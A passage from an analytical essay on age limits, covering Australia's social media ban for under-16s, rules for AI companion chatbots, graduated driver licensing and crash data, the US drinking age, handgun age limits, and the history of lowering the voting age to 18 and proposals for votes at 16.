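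Two-thirds of the parents whose child still had an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. Some platforms prompted children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check, and some let children repeat the same check until they passed. In a commercial survey reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026), only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said the scan had classified them as over 16.

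Fewer children felt left out and parents felt less pressure, consistent with the minister's argument about a common rule. Teachers told the regulator that some pupils seemed relieved. But the study's organisers say it is too early to tell whether the law is achieving its aims, and so far the results mainly reflect how hard the platforms have tried.

The regulator can ask a court to fine a platform that fails to take reasonable steps. The maximum fine was A$49.5 million when the law passed. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a June bill to raise it to A$99 million and let the regulator demand internal emails and board minutes. In October the government named Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube as the services it expected to face court action, but *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nobody had yet filed a case.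 The regulator has to prove what each platform could reasonably have done, which is harder than proving that children still use it.

### AI companions

The UK plans a minimum age of 18 for AI "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or roleplay. The government announced in June 2026 that general-purpose chatbots will also have to restrict similar functions for under-18s (*Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move*).

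Madeline Reinecke, who studies moral development at Oxford, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK Government announcing a ban on social media* that a British 16-year-old can consent to sex and surgery but will not be able to flirt with a chatbot. She sees no conclusive evidence that the chatbot is riskier.

The law of sexual consent suggests an answer, since England raises the age to 18 when the older partner has power over the younger one, as a teacher does. A chatbot whose maker earns money by keeping a teenager talking may be more like the teacher than like a boyfriend her own age. But this reasoning extends further than the government wants, because it applies equally to a chatbot that a lonely 15-year-old uses for comfort. In Reinecke's research, young people working as co-researchers rated romance with AI as an unlikely problem and over-reliance on AI for emotional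 support as a likely one. For everyone under 16, she would restrict the features that make chatbots seem human and hold users' attention.

California's approach is closer to hers. A law in force since January 2026 sets no minimum age, but when a companion service knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also keep sexually explicit images from them. A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 would ban AI companions for all minors and require age checks.

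### Other countries and the American states

The UK is following Australia in banning under-16s from social media, with changes. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports that the ban will begin on 26 May and that platforms will need "highly-effective age checks". According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, ministers will use powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, so they can make regulations without another act. Livestreaming and contact with strangers will be off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds. Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s* explains that this should soften the "digital cliff-edge" for teenagers who arrive at 16 with no experience. These defaults work like a restricted driving licence, but there is no learner stage before 16.

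Elsewhere in Europe, lawmakers often favour 15. A new Greek law bans social media for under-15s, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says govt* (2026). France's National Assembly voted for the same age in January 2026. In November 2025, a Danish plan also proposed 15 but would let parents give permission from 13, and the European Parliament called for 16 with a similar exception. Such exceptions weaken the argument from common rules, because children whose parents refuse will again know others whose parents agreed.

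Asian governments use more varied methods. Malaysia announced a ban for under-16s in late 2025. An Indonesian regulation of the same year sorts services by risk and allows children under 16 to have accounts only on low-risk services, with a parent's permission. Singapore is considering daily time limits for teenagers. Since 2021, China has limited minors to three hours of online games in an ordinary week, and it enforces the limit through real-name registration.

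American state laws mostly rely on parents, and courts have blocked several of them. In 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' accounts, ruling that they violated the right to free speech. Florida bars children under 14 from platforms with certain addictive features and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A judge blocked that law too, but an appeal court let the state enforce it from November 2025 while the case continued. A 2025 Virginia law instead limits under-16s to one hour a day per app by default, and parents can change the limit.

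These cases depend on the principle, which Australia does not share, that children have free speech rights and the state cannot choose which ideas they may encounter. The US Supreme Court applied it in 2011 when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check ages, but states have long had the power to keep sexual material from minors.

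### Exploitative design against speech and privacy

The case for the new limits resembles Silbaugh's case for protecting minors from lenders. The platform has studied millions of users, which gives it an advantage over a 13-year-old however intelligent she is. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told a UK Parliament committee that many of the design decisions he worked on affected things known to influence children's mental health.

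Many critics accept all this and conclude that governments should make platforms change their design. Elvira Perez Vallejos, a professor of digital technology at Nottingham, told the Science Media Centre that companies should have to turn off infinite scrolling and algorithmic feeds by default. Naomi Lott, a law lecturer at Reading, worries that once a platform is officially for over-16s, its owner can blame younger children who get in, or their parents. A ban that leaves the feed unchanged also does nothing for older teenagers and adults.

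Since March 2026, Australia's age limit has applied only to services with a recommender feature or certain features for logged-in users. A platform that removed these features would apparently fall outside the limit, so companies now have some reason to redesign. But the regulator found that all ten platforms it had listed were still covered.

Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project are challenging the ban in Australia's High Court, arguing that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called it a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government's lawyer said the burden is modest, because children can still see some content without an account and the law does not target any viewpoint. He also spoke of proven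 positive effects, which goes beyond what the regulator's own study has established. The court heard the case in early November and has yet to rule.

His point about logged-out viewing holds for a child who only wants to read, but a child without an account cannot post or join a group. That loss is probably small for a popular 14-year-old who uses several messaging apps, but it may be large for a gay teenager in a small town or a disabled teenager who finds it hard to leave the house. Matt Williams, a criminologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre that such young people may lose the support they find online.

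The ban's conflict with privacy is more awkward, because it protects children from companies that gather large amounts of personal data but requires those companies to collect evidence of age. An official told the Australian Senate in 2024 that every account holder would have to verify their age, adults included. To limit the damage, the law requires platforms to destroy the information after using it and bars them from insisting on government identification. In practice, many platforms have guessed ages from clues such as birthday posts. This spares most adults a check and helps explain why two-thirds of those parents said nobody had asked. Meta wants phone systems or app stores to supply a single age signal, which could reduce the number of checks but would move much of the work to Apple and Google.

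Young people have had little direct part in the litigation over their own rights. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that two 15-year-olds, Noah Jones and Macy Neyland, were plaintiffs in the Digital Freedom Project's challenge to the ban but were removed because of worries about legal costs. Jones had turned 16 by the hearing, so the ban no longer applied to him.

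## The view that age limits protect other people: driving, alcohol and firearms

A 15-year-old who joins Instagram with a false birthday mainly puts herself at risk, but a 17-year-old who takes a bend too fast can kill her passenger or an oncoming cyclist. When an age limit exists to protect other people, a young person may have to wait because of the harm her age group does, even if she understands exactly what she is doing.

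Northern Ireland's new driving rules reflect this view. Since 1 October 2026, newly qualified drivers under 24 can carry only one passenger aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. for their first six months. Drivers aged 17 to 23 hold 8% of licences but account for 24% of fatal or serious collisions, according to the Department for Infrastructure's *Graduated Driver Licensing*. They have about 3.6 times as many such collisions per licence as older drivers.

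The passenger limit also binds a careful 18-year-old who passed her test first time, though nobody claims that she drives badly. This seems less fair than assessing each person's competence, because a girl whom a doctor finds not to be Gillick competent can ask what she misunderstood and try again, but no young driver can prove that she will never crash. But a fixed age based on competence also judges people by their group. And while a patient can say that the risk of an operation is hers to take, a driver also puts her passengers and strangers at risk.

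### Young men and old drivers

If accident rates justify restricting a group, the same argument could apply to sex as well as age. *Sex and racial/ethnic disparities in motor vehicle crash fatalities among U.S. Teens* gives yearly death rates for American drivers aged 15 to 19 between 2015 and 2023 of 9.5 per 100,000 for males and 3.5 for females. These figures count only the drivers' own deaths, not those of other people, and boys may drive more, but the gap is large.

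Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the rule by showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of women. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the US Supreme Court struck the rule down, partly because a 2% arrest rate was too weak a link to justify treating every young man as a likely drunk driver. Most drinking ages would also fail by that standard, since the great majority of 20-year-olds of either sex never hit anyone while driving drunk.

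The best defence of using age is that an age limit restricts everyone for the same number of years, whereas a stricter rule for men would restrict them for life. Someone who has to wait until 21 to drink is as free as anyone else afterwards, and the roads are safer for her because other people have to wait too.

This defence would also cover limits on old drivers, since most people hope to reach old age. But governments usually check old drivers individually and rarely restrict them as a group. *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* compared American states' renewal rules from 1986 to 2011. Drivers aged 85 and over had markedly fewer fatal crashes where they had to renew in person, but road tests made no clear difference. The British government began consulting in January 2026 on compulsory eyesight tests for drivers over 70.

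There are decent reasons for the difference. An 80-year-old who loses her licence will probably never get it back, whereas a teenager who has to wait for one loses a few months of driving. An optician can measure failing eyesight, but a driving examiner can't tell how a boy will drive with three friends in the car. It probably also matters that 80-year-olds vote in large numbers and most 17-year-olds can't vote yet.

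### Licences in stages

Graduated licensing tries to reduce the risk without keeping young people off the road altogether. New Zealand introduced the first full scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*, which also reports that youth and inexperience each raise the risk of a crash independently. Florida followed in 1996, and every American state had some version by 2012. *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents* describes the usual steps:

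1. With a learner's permit, a teenager can drive only when a fully licensed driver supervises her. This is the stage that gave Zimring his picture of adolescence.
2. An intermediate licence lets her drive alone, but not late at night and, in many states, not with several young passengers.
3. A full licence removes these limits.

The same article puts the crash rate of American 16-year-olds, per kilometre driven, at about four times that of drivers aged 30 to 59. Early studies linked the schemes to fewer fatal crashes. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) found that fatal crash rates at ages 15 to 17 were 30% lower in states with strong laws than in states with weak ones. The NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) put the reduction at 8 to 14% for 16- and 17-year-olds.

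Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers*, also looked at what happened when the restrictions ended. They used quarterly counts of fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007, and adjusted for other influences on crash rates. The table compares periods when a state limited both night driving and passengers with periods when it limited neither. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer fatal crashes, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

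**Fatal crashes and graduated licensing in the United States, 1986–2007**

| Driver's age | Drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people a year | Ratio, both limits against neither | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 | 0.83–1.01 |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.23 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 |
| 16 to 19 together | not given | 0.97 | 0.92–1.03 |

So the schemes were associated with far fewer fatal crashes at 16 and somewhat more at 18, and the total for teenagers barely changed. In his dissertation, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program*, Masten (2011) calculated that all special licensing rules for teenagers had a net effect of 544 fewer drivers in fatal crashes over twelve years, or about 45 a year. Crashes were killing nearly 5,000 drivers and passengers aged 16 to 19 nationwide each year.

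Masten thought the most likely reason for the rise at 18 was that some teenagers wait until then to get a licence, because in most states the restrictions apply only to younger drivers. In California, fewer people got licences at 16 and 17 after the scheme began, and more got them at 18 and 19. Those who wait can also skip compulsory driver training, and they start driving at an age when more of their friends drink. Other studies had found smaller changes at 18 that could be due to chance, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

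Later research supports part of this explanation. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 licence applicants aged 16 to 24 in Ohio. The 16- and 17-year-olds, who had to go through the graduated scheme and formal training, did better in the licensing exams than older applicants. People who got their licences at 18, just outside the scheme, crashed the most in their first year. But few people seem to wait in order to avoid the rules. In a 2012 survey, *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, young people gave reasons such as not having a car or being able to get around without one. Those who start late may therefore be poorer, or differ in other ways that affect how often they crash.

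It is also unclear how much the schemes teach teenagers. Masten found that states did best when they made teenagers hold a learner's permit for 9 to 12 months. But states that required 50 to 60 hours of supervised practice had about 11% more fatal crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19 than states with no such requirement. Practice is unlikely to make people worse drivers, so perhaps parents sign the forms without supervising the hours. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024) note in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* that driver error, particularly in spotting and reacting to hazards, causes about three-quarters of novices' crashes. The schemes probably save lives mostly by keeping 16-year-olds out of dangerous situations. That is worth doing, but it is a weaker argument for stages than the claim that each one prepares a teenager for the next.

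Northern Ireland's scheme avoids some of these problems. New car drivers of any age must wait six months before taking the test and complete a training logbook, so nobody can avoid these requirements by waiting until 18. They then display an "R" plate for two years. Besides these rules for inexperienced drivers, the scheme has a passenger limit aimed at young drivers, which ends at 24. It exempts immediate family and does not apply if someone aged 21 or over who has held a full licence for three years sits in the front. The department expects parents and young people to do most of the enforcing, which may be optimistic, especially late at night on rural roads.

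The government in Great Britain has favoured a milder change, consulting in 2026 on making learners wait three or six months before their test, without passenger limits afterwards. The road safety charity Brake, in *Now we must follow the example*, wants it to copy Northern Ireland. An EU directive adopted in October 2025 will let 17-year-olds drive a car with an experienced driver beside them until they turn 18. It also puts new drivers on probation for at least two years, with tougher penalties for offences such as drink-driving. Member states have about four years to apply it.

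Arkansas does nearly the opposite. Porter, Miller and colleagues (2018) explain in *Is a driver's license age waiver worth a teen's life?* that parents there can ask for a waiver that lets a 14- or 15-year-old drive alone. A waiver may help a family that has no other way to get a child to school, but the family's need does not make the child a safer driver.

### Drinking at 21

Between 1970 and 1975, 29 American states lowered their drinking ages, many of them to 18, around the time that 18-year-olds gained the vote. Researchers soon reported more crashes among young drivers, and from 1976 some states began to raise the age again. Because drinking ages differed between states, a 19-year-old could drive across a state line to a bar and drive home drunk. One state's low age therefore put people in neighboring states at risk, which was a good argument for a national rule.

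Congress used federal highway money to pressure states into setting a drinking age of 21. Under the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984, a state that let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public would lose 5% of that money in the first year and 10% after that. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in 1987. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

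*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009), by the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin, measures the effect of the American drinking age by comparing people just under 21 with people just over it. Someone aged 20 years and 11 months is almost the same as someone aged 21 years and one month in maturity, income and driving experience, but only the older one can legally buy a drink. Any sudden jump in deaths at 21 is therefore probably due to the law. Comparing deaths before and after a change in the drinking age works poorly, because cars, seat belts and policing changed over the same years.

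They found that people drank on 21% more days at that point, and the death rate rose by 9%. Most of the extra deaths came from car crashes, alcohol itself and suicide. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke reworked the figures in their textbook *Mastering 'Metrics* (2015). In their main estimate, annual deaths per 100,000 people jumped by about 7.7, from about 95, and car crashes accounted for 4.5 of the increase. Homicides hardly changed.

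Birthday parties alone probably don't explain the jump in deaths at 21. Angrist and Pischke point out that deaths do not jump after the 20th or 22nd birthday. The increase at 21 also lasts well beyond the week of the party.

These figures cover deaths among the young people themselves, so they support the age limit as a protection for drinkers at least as much as a protection for other people. A later paper, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime* (2015), is more useful on harm to others. Carpenter and Dobkin applied the same method to arrests in California and found that people just over 21 were 5.9% more likely to be arrested than people just under 21. Most of the increase came from assaults, alcohol-related offences and nuisance crimes.

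The economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum are more sceptical about the 1984 act. In *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009), they compared traffic deaths across states over thirty years. They found that any reduction in deaths came from states that had raised the age before Congress pressured them, and even there it did not last much beyond the first year. The states that acted early may have cared more about drink-driving and enforced the law better.

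The two results can both be true. Carpenter and Dobkin measured what happens when people who have waited for legal access get it, not what a state gains over many years by raising the age from 18 to 21. Some of the deaths that a higher age prevents at 19 may happen at 21 instead. A jump at 21 also doesn't show that 21 is the right age. If the limit were 23, the jump would probably come at 23, and someone who cared only about reducing deaths could use it to argue for 25. At some point, the freedom of people who drink without hurting anyone has to count against the lives saved.

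### Handguns at 18 or 21

Since 1968, federal law has allowed licensed dealers to sell rifles and shotguns to 18-year-olds but handguns only to people aged 21 and over. A dealer who breaks the rule can lose the licence and go to prison for up to five years. Congress thought easy access to handguns was contributing to youth crime and complained about sales to "thrill-bent juveniles". In 1968 the age of majority was still 21 in most states, so the limit applied mainly to minors. It became a restriction on adults when the states lowered the age of majority to 18.

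The case for the limit still relies on group risk. *Gun Groups Applaud DOJ Opinion on Under-21 Handgun Sales* (Lickenbrock, 2026), published on a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, reports that people aged 18 to 20 commit gun homicides at three times the rate of people over 21. The older group includes pensioners, so the difference between 20-year-olds and 22-year-olds is probably much smaller. The law also has large gaps. An 18-year-old can get a handgun as a gift, have his parents buy one for him, or buy one from a private seller in states that allow it.

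Driving is a privilege that American states can restrict on the strength of accident statistics, but owning a gun is a constitutional right. Since the Supreme Court's *Bruen* decision in 2022, governments have had to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation, so a high homicide rate is not enough. Federal appeals courts that have upheld age limits noted that people under 21 were minors in the eighteenth century and their contracts were voidable, so sellers had good reason not to give them credit for a gun. These courts have thus used the rule that helped Joseph Dodson return his truck to support keeping handguns from 20-year-olds. Opponents of the limits answer that early militia laws mostly required men to serve from 18 and to bring their own weapons.

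The appeals courts are split three to three (Pantazi, 2026, *DOJ won't enforce handgun ban for 18- to 20-year-olds*). Their cases covered more than sales. A court struck down a Pennsylvania law that barred people aged 18 to 20 from carrying guns in public during a declared emergency (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court turns away cases testing firearm age restrictions*). On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear that case and four others about age limits. Only Justice Thomas recorded that he would have heard one of them, a challenge to the federal limit on handgun sales (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2026, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/6/2026*).

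By then the federal government had largely stopped defending its own law. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2025), noted that the Justice Department had not asked the Supreme Court to review an appeals court ruling against the limit. In September 2026, T. Elliot Gaiser concluded in the department's Office of Legal Counsel opinion *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 922* (2026) that the government may not prosecute dealers for selling handguns to law-abiding people aged 18 to 20. In the department's *Justice Department Concludes Federal Ban on Handgun Sales to 18 to 20-Year-Olds* (2026), he pointed out that people of this age can vote, serve on juries, face the draft and receive adult punishments. His argument is that they are adults, so it would apply whatever their crime rate.

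The law remains in force. Gaiser's opinion does not bind judges, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also does not settle whether the federal firearms agency can still take away a dealer's licence for such a sale. Pantazi reports that even the Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun-rights group challenging the limit in court, was not yet telling dealers they could sell, because the agency had not changed its published guidance. On 4 November the Second Amendment Foundation, another gun-rights group, was still trying to widen a ruling on young adults' handgun purchases, according to JPFO's *SAF FIGHTS TO EXPAND SCOPE OF YOUNG ADULT HANDGUN PURCHASE BAN RULING* (2026).

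States also set their own age limits, and several have survived in court. A Maryland court upheld the state's gun ban for people under 21 (Knighton, 2026, *Maryland Court Upholds Gun Ban for Adults Under 21*), and a federal court upheld Hawaii's ban on firearm purchases by people under 21 (Charles, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds State Law Barring Citizens Under 21 From Buying Firearms*). In December 2026, a 19-year-old who wants to buy a handgun in a shop therefore needs to live in a state that allows it and find a dealer willing to rely on the Justice Department's assurance.

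## The view that burdens earn rights: military service and the vote

Some people argue that those who carry an adult's burdens have earned an adult's rights, whether or not anyone has tested their maturity. Americans have argued this way since the Second World War, usually about the vote. Annenberg Classroom traces the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote" to 1941, when every state had a voting age of 21. T. Elliot Gaiser argued that 18-year-olds should be able to buy handguns partly because the government can draft them.

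### Two arguments in one slogan

People who use the slogan may mean either of two things. One is an argument about fairness:

1. A government should not force people to risk their lives in a war unless they have a say in choosing the leaders who decide on it.
2. The government forces 18-year-olds to risk their lives in wars.
3. So 18-year-olds should have the vote.

The other is an argument about competence:

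1. Anyone with enough judgement and discipline to fight in a war has enough to vote.
2. The army accepts 18-year-olds as fit to fight.
3. So 18-year-olds are fit to vote.

The argument that fitness to fight shows competence to vote is weak. Army doctors check a recruit's heart and eyesight, and his sergeant teaches him to follow orders quickly, but a voter has to weigh rival claims with nobody giving orders. Emanuel Celler, a New York congressman who opposed votes at 18 for decades, argued in 1954 that young men's habit of obedience would make them easy prey for corrupt politicians. Some supporters of votes at 18 also disliked the competence argument. *The ‘Qualified Voter’ and the Minimum Voting Age*, Jenny Diamond Cheng's history of the American debate, quotes Senator Stephen Young calling it "the perfect example of a non sequitur". Many people whom no army would take, such as 80-year-olds,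 also vote competently.

The fairness argument is stronger, and it survives some of the usual objections. In 1970 Representative John Rarick objected that it would logically take the vote from women, because the government did not draft them. But the argument is only that being drafted is enough to earn the vote, so women can have earned it another way. The argument is also about having a say, whether or not people use it, so it doesn't matter that many soldiers never vote.

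Taken strictly, the view that burdens earn rights also gives the vote to a 19-year-old conscript but not to his sister, or to a classmate who is medically unfit to serve. Britain once had a law roughly like this, which few people would want now. The Representation of the People Act 1918 let men vote at 19 if they had served in the First World War, while other men had to be 21. It also took the vote from many conscientious objectors for five years.

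The argument also fails to justify 18 in particular. Because Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years, a man who turned 18 in January 1967 could be sent to Vietnam by a Congress elected when he was 17. The voting age would have to be 16 to guarantee every 18-year-old conscript an earlier chance to vote for the House.

Finally, a government can also make the two ages match by raising the draft age to 21, and the fairness argument gives no reason to prefer lowering the voting age instead. Anyone who does prefer it must have another reason, such as the army's need for 18-year-olds or a belief that they would vote sensibly.

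### From the draft to the Twenty-Sixth Amendment

In October 1942, as Congress prepared to lower the draft age from 20 to 18, Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that men drafted at 18 should be able to vote at 18. Jennings Randolph, then a congressman from West Virginia, proposed a constitutional amendment that year to do this. Georgia lowered its voting age to 18 in 1943, but most states that considered the change rejected it.

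President Eisenhower took up the fairness argument in 1954. Constitutional Accountability Center's *The 26th Amendment and the Progressive Constitution* quotes him as saying that young citizens "should participate in the political process that produces this fateful summons". An amendment to lower the voting age reached the Senate floor that year and won a majority, 34 to 24, but fell five votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Celler chaired the House Judiciary Committee for most of the next two decades and refused for years to hold hearings on the subject.

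Cheng shows that by then supporters relied heavily on a different argument, that young people had become good voters. They talked about high schools, civics classes and television. Senator Everett Dirksen contrasted the modern 18-year-old with the youth who grew up in a log cabin and drank water from a gourd. In 1959 Senator Kenneth Keating cited a Gallup poll in which people aged 18 to 20 knew more basic political facts than any other age group.

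The argument from education avoided a weakness in the argument from burdens. Some supporters had extended the list of burdens from military service to paying taxes and being answerable to the courts, but children pay sales tax and in many states could be convicted of crimes. Education gave supporters a reason not to lower the voting age below 18. But if knowledge earned the vote, badly informed adults had a doubtful claim to it, which very few politicians wanted to say.

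Then the student protests of the late 1960s changed many people's views of young people's judgment. Senator Spessard Holland warned that people between 18 and 21 were especially drawn to radical movements. Supporters replied that the protesters were a tiny minority. Neither side had much evidence about how 18-year-olds voted, although Georgia and Kentucky had let them vote for years. George H. W. Bush, then a congressman, looked at voting patterns in the two states and found "nothing radical".

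In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age to 18 for all elections by ordinary statute, citing the "national defense responsibilities" of young citizens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Sixth Amendment and Reduction of the Voting Age (Part 3)* (2025), President Nixon signed the law but doubted that Congress had the power to pass it, and told his attorney general to have the courts decide.

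The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Oregon v. Mitchell* in December 1970. Four justices thought Congress could lower the voting age for every election, and four thought it could not do so for any. Justice Hugo Black cast the deciding vote, holding that Congress could set the age for national elections but not for state and local ones.

After the ruling, an 18-year-old in most states could vote for president but not for governor, so officials would have to keep two sets of registration books. Randolph, by now a senator, introduced his amendment again in January 1971. According to Part 4 of the Congressional Research Service's series, the Senate committee argued mainly that 18-year-olds were mature and informed enough to vote, that they already carried adult responsibilities such as taxes and military service, and that voting would give them a peaceful way to influence society. Celler himself introduced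 the House version.

The Senate passed the amendment unanimously and the House by 401 votes to 19 (Part 5). It went to the states on 23 March. The U.S. Senate's *Passage and Ratification of the Twenty-Sixth Amendment* notes that North Carolina became the 38th state to ratify it on 1 July, completing the process in 100 days.

It's unclear how much of this the slogan achieved. The Heritage Foundation's *Suffrage—Age* argues that Congress wrote the amendment mainly to overturn *Oregon v. Mitchell*. That explains why the amendment succeeded so quickly after similar proposals had failed for 28 years, since states suddenly had a practical reason to agree. It doesn't explain why Congress had passed the 1970 statute in the first place. The war was probably a large part of the reason, since, as the National Constitution Center points out, so many of the Americans killed in Vietnam were between 18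 and 20.

The United States stopped drafting people in 1973 but kept the voting age at 18, and most states lowered their ages of majority as well. If the draft had been the only reason to let 18-year-olds vote, ending it should have reopened the question of the voting age.

### Soldiers at 16

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, but its army still accepts volunteers at 16 if their parents agree. Its policy is not to send them to fight before 18, and they can choose to leave before then. Recruits can therefore already vote by the time the army can send them into combat, so the fairness argument supports a British voting age of 18 rather than 16.

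The main international rules are in a protocol to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the General Assembly adopted in 2000 and more than 170 countries have joined. It forbids governments to conscript anyone under 18 and requires them to take all feasible measures to keep soldiers under 18 out of direct combat. Governments may accept volunteers aged 16 or over, provided that they join freely, prove their age, have their parents' informed consent and know what the service involves. The protocol is stricter with rebel groups, which should not recruit anyone under 18, even as a volunteer.

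**Enlistment and voting ages in four countries, 2026**

| Country | Youngest volunteer | Conscription | Voting age, national elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | None | 18 |
| United States | 17 | None since 1973, though men must register at 18 | 18 |
| Austria | 17 | Men from 18 | 16 |
| Brazil | 17 | Men from 18 | 16 |

The protocol treats enlistment as something young people need protection from, and children's rights groups want Britain to raise its enlistment age to 18. Someone troubled that a 16-year-old can join the army but not vote could consistently support either that change or lowering the voting age to 16.

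### Taxes and a stake in the future

Starmer's 2024 remark grouped soldiers with workers and taxpayers. His government's policy paper on the voting bill, *Votes at 16* (2026), mentions none of them among its reasons. It says that decisions made now will affect young people for their whole lives, and that people who vote early are more likely to keep voting.

Dropping the tax argument was probably wise. A 16-year-old apprentice in England who earns £14,000 a year pays £286 in income tax, but her eight-year-old brother also pays tax, through VAT, when he buys sweets. A pensioner on a low income may pay no income tax, and few people think she should lose her vote. Foreign residents pay the same taxes as their neighbours, but most cannot vote for members of Parliament.

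The argument that young people should vote because they have the most future ahead of them has a similar flaw, since it applies most strongly to newborns. It supports letting people vote as soon as they can do so reasonably well, but evidence about competence must settle what age that is.

Silbaugh objects to votes at 16 because of the harm it could do to young voters, not because of their competence or any harm to the country. American courts protect campaign speech strongly, so if 16-year-olds could vote, candidates and political groups could claim a right to reach them that parents and legislators would find hard to limit. The British bill deals with part of this problem. People could register from 14, but until they turned 16 their details would stay off any published register and they could not make political donations. At 16 and 17 they could donate, and be approached by campaigners,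 like any other voter.

### How 16- and 17-year-olds vote

Several places have let 16- and 17-year-olds vote long enough for researchers to study their turnout. In the early elections after the change, they usually voted at higher rates than people a few years older.

**Turnout among the youngest voters**

| Election | Aged 16 and 17 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna regional election, 2010 | About 64% | About 56% of those aged 18 to 20 |
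| Krems city election, Austria, 2012 | About 56% | About 46% of those aged 18 to 20 |
| Norwegian local elections, 20 trial municipalities, 2011 | About 58% | About 46% of older first-time voters |
| Scottish independence referendum, 2014 | 75% | 54% of those aged 18 to 24 |

The Austrian figures come from electoral records, which Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer analysed. The Scottish figures come from an Electoral Commission survey, and people tend to exaggerate how often they vote. The difference is probably too large for exaggeration to explain fully, unless 16-year-olds exaggerate much more than 20-year-olds.

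The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026), written by a group that campaigns for the change, offers a plausible explanation. Most 16-year-olds live at home and go to school, where parents and teachers can help them through their first election. Many 18-year-olds have just moved, and only 60% of people aged 18 and 19 are on the British electoral register, compared with 96% of those over 65. But when 16- and 17-year-olds in Wales could first vote for the Welsh parliament in 2021, fewer than half of them registered.

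The claim that early voting creates a habit is harder to test, because people who first voted at 16 and people who first voted at 18 were born at different times and lived through different elections. Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner surveyed young Scots after the 2021 Scottish Parliament election. Those who could vote from 16 or 17 were more likely to have voted than slightly older people who had to wait until 18, even though turnout normally rises with age. This is good evidence of a lasting effect, but some of the early voters had cast their first vote in the unusually exciting independence referendum. The research found no lasting effect on other kinds of political activity. Differences between social classes also narrowed at first, but the Electoral Reform Society itself doesn't claim that this lasted.

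Turnout is weak evidence of whether young people vote well. The best-known study of that question, by Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger, used a survey taken before Austria's 2009 European Parliament election to compare people's stated political views with the party they planned to support. The choices of 16- and 17-year-olds matched their views about as well as older people's choices did. The younger group knew only slightly less about politics, though they were less likely to say they would vote. The result is reassuring, but such a survey reaches a limited number of 16- and 17-year-olds, so it could easily miss a modest difference. It also measures whether people pick a party that agrees with them, not whether their views are sensible. That seems the right standard, since nobody applies a stricter one to adults.

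British evidence from before any of these reforms was less favourable. In 2006 Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton reported that people under 18 were less interested in politics than adults, knew less about it and had less consistent opinions, and they recommended keeping the voting age at 18. An obvious reply is that people who cannot vote have little reason to follow politics, and would learn more about it if they could vote.

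Two studies have tested that reply, and neither supported it. Johannes Bergh compared 16- and 17-year-olds in the Norwegian trial municipalities, where they could vote, with those elsewhere. He found no clear difference in their political interest, their confidence in understanding politics or the consistency of their opinions, and those who could vote were behind 18-year-olds on these measures. In Sweden, Olof Rosenqvist compared young people who turned 18 just in time to vote in an election with those who turned 18 just too late. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, so his study isolates the effect of being able to vote better than Bergh's does. He found that those who could vote knew no more about politics than those who could not.

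German research points the other way. The Electoral Reform Society reports that 16- and 17-year-olds with the vote were more likely to look for information, talk about politics with family and friends, and use online tools that match voters to parties. They also felt better informed, and perhaps they were, but that feeling is weaker evidence than the Swedish study's measure of what people knew.

The society also says that Austrians who got the vote at 16 or 17 were less cynical and more satisfied with democracy than older voters. But young people might well be less cynical than older people whatever the voting age, so comparing age groups can't show that the vote was the cause.

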